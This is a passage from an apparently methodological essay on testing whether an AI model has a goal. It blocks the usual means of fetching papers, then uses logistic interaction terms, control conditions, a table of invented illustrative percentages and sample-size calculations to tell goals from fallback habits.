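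Diversion also gives clues about what people wanted. Peanut M&Ms and Twix gained the most when Snickers was removed, which suggests that many customers wanted chocolate rather than just something to eat. But this doesn't prove they had a goal. *Product removal*, a marketing study, points out that removing a product disrupts shoppers' routines and forces them to choose again. A shopper who bought Snickers from habit may only start to think about what she wants when she finds the column empty.

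### Goal strength multiplied by blocking

To separate a goal from a fallback habit, a researcher can fit a model that predicts when an assistant will use B. Let *Z* be 1 if A is blocked and 0 if it is open, and let *G* be the strength of the goal:

log odds of using B = a + bG + cZ + dGZ

The log odds are the logarithm of the probability of using B divided by the probability of not using it. Each term has a different meaning:

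- *a* is the assistant's tendency to use B when it doesn't have the goal and A is open.
- *b* shows how much the goal increases the use of B while A is still open. For a pure backup, this may be zero.
- *c* shows how much blocking A increases the use of B without the goal. A fallback habit would make it positive.
- *d* shows how much more blocking A increases the use of B when the goal is stronger.

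The last term, called an interaction, provides most of the evidence. Assistants with a strong goal might use B more just because they are busier, which would affect only *b*. Every assistant might turn to B after an error message, which would affect only *c*. But if an assistant uses B because it leads to the papers, losing A should increase its use of B more when its goal of getting the papers is stronger.

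Suppose an assistant uses B in 30% of runs when it wants the papers and A is blocked, and in 5% of runs in every other condition. Then *b* and *c* are both zero. The odds of using B rise from 5:95 to 30:70, a factor of 8.1, and *d* is the natural logarithm of that factor, 2.1.

This model also answers Else Frenkel-Brunswik's objection that a factor has the same link to a behaviour in every situation. In this model, the link between the goal and the use of B is *b* when A is open and *b* + *d* when A is blocked. A standard factor model of passive data includes only *b*.

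The researcher has to determine *G* without relying on the use of B during the block, or the argument is circular. The researcher could measure how hard each assistant works when all the databases are open, but hard-working assistants may also be more skilled, and skill could produce the same interaction. A better method is to set *G* directly, by running some copies of an assistant when the user wants the papers and others when the user no longer wants them, as in a devaluation experiment.

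The choice of scale can change the conclusion. Suppose blocking A raises the use of B from 5% to 10% without the goal, and from 30% to 47.5% with it. The increase is 5 percentage points without the goal and 17.5 with it, which looks like an interaction. But the odds rise by the same factor of 2.1 in both cases, so *d* is zero. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results.

### Controls for a test battery

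A battery based on this model would give an assistant many different requests, each with a usual means and at least one alternative. It needs four controls:

- **An unpractised alternative.** The assistant should never before have used B after a failure of A. The block should also not come with a message that tells it to try something else, as in some of the existing tests with blocked tools.
- **Proof that the assistant can use the alternative.** In separate runs, the researcher asks it to fetch a paper from B.
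- **A matched action that serves another end.** This could be a database D that is as easy to query as B but contains only photographs. If the use of D rises as much as the use of B, the assistant may just be trying things at random.
- **A devalued condition.** In some runs with A blocked, the user no longer wants the papers.

The next table shows why all four are useful. It gives invented percentages of runs for five assistants:

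| Assistant | Uses B: A open, papers wanted | Uses B: A blocked, papers wanted | Uses B: A blocked, papers not wanted | Uses D: A blocked, papers wanted | Uses B when asked to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the goal | 5 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| Has a fallback habit | 5 | 30 | 30 | 5 | 95 |
| Tries anything after a failure | 5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 95 |
| Has the goal but can't use B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
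| Has neither the goal nor a fallback | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 95 |

The top three assistants are identical in the first two results columns. The devalued condition distinguishes the one with the goal from the other two, and the photographs distinguish the fallback habit from random attempts. Neither of the last two assistants switches, although one of them could have.

Real results will be harder to interpret. An assistant that wants the papers but doesn't know what database D contains might reasonably try it, so greater use of D doesn't prove that the assistant has no goal. The researcher could tell the assistant what each database holds and repeat the test.

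### How many runs does a test need?

Suppose the assistant uses B in 5 of 100 runs with A open and in 30 of 100 runs with A blocked. The difference is 25 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance if someone repeated the experiment, is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 100 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100) = 0.051

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 15 to 35 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With only 20 runs in each condition, the same percentages would mean 1 run in one condition and 6 in the other. A gap at least that large would appear about 9% of the time even if blocking had no effect. A researcher needs about 35 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 25 points.

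A clear result can still be small. If the assistant gets the paper from A in 90 of the 100 open runs and in none of the blocked ones, the substitution fraction is 25 ÷ 90, or 0.28. With A blocked, the assistant doesn't find another way in most of the runs where it would have used A.

Testing the interaction takes four conditions, because the researcher also needs open and blocked runs in which nobody wants the papers. If the assistant uses B in 5% of runs in each of those two conditions, blocking still raises the use of B by 25 percentage points more when someone wants the papers than when nobody does, with an interval of about 13 to 37 points.

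A partial fallback habit makes the goal's effect much harder to detect. Suppose the assistant uses B in 20% of blocked runs even when nobody wants the papers. Blocking then adds 25 points with the goal and 15 without it, so only 10 points depend on the goal. With 100 runs per condition, the interval for that difference runs from about −3 to 23 points. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 365 runs per condition. That may be expensive, but it is far more feasible with software than with rats.

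These figures assume that the runs are independent. A hundred runs of the same request mostly show what the assistant does with that request. If a researcher runs ten requests ten times each, and runs of the same request have a correlation of 0.3, the hundred runs give about as much precision as 27 independent ones. Using the same requests in every condition recovers some of the lost precision, because differences between requests partly cancel out when the conditions are compared.

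### Choosing an end to test

All three methods require a hypothesis about the goal. The researcher must first propose that the fingers are producing a total of 20 newtons, that the user is moving a particular character, or that A, B and C are means of getting papers. If the hypothesis is wrong, a real goal can look like noise. A researcher who thinks an assistant's goal is to get papers from databases will not recognize writing to a librarian as a substitute.

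A plausible guess about what the nervous system controls isn't enough, because *Assessing running stability* warns that a quantity may matter a great deal for the mechanics of running without being controlled. The best protection is to test rival guesses against each other. Sternad and colleagues describe a study of pistol shooting that did this with the uncontrolled manifold method. It tested whether people's arm movements varied in ways that kept the direction of the barrel steady or in ways that kept the arm's centre of mass steady, and the evidence favoured the barrel's direction.

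A blocking experiment can measure means substitution directly through the choice of alternatives. For example, an assistant that only wants a full folder should turn to a database of unrelated papers as readily as to B.

Passive data can still suggest what to test. If the number of papers in the folder hardly varies from month to month, the assistant may be trying to keep it steady. Deleting a few papers would test that guess, and blocking A would show whether the assistant has another way to replace them.
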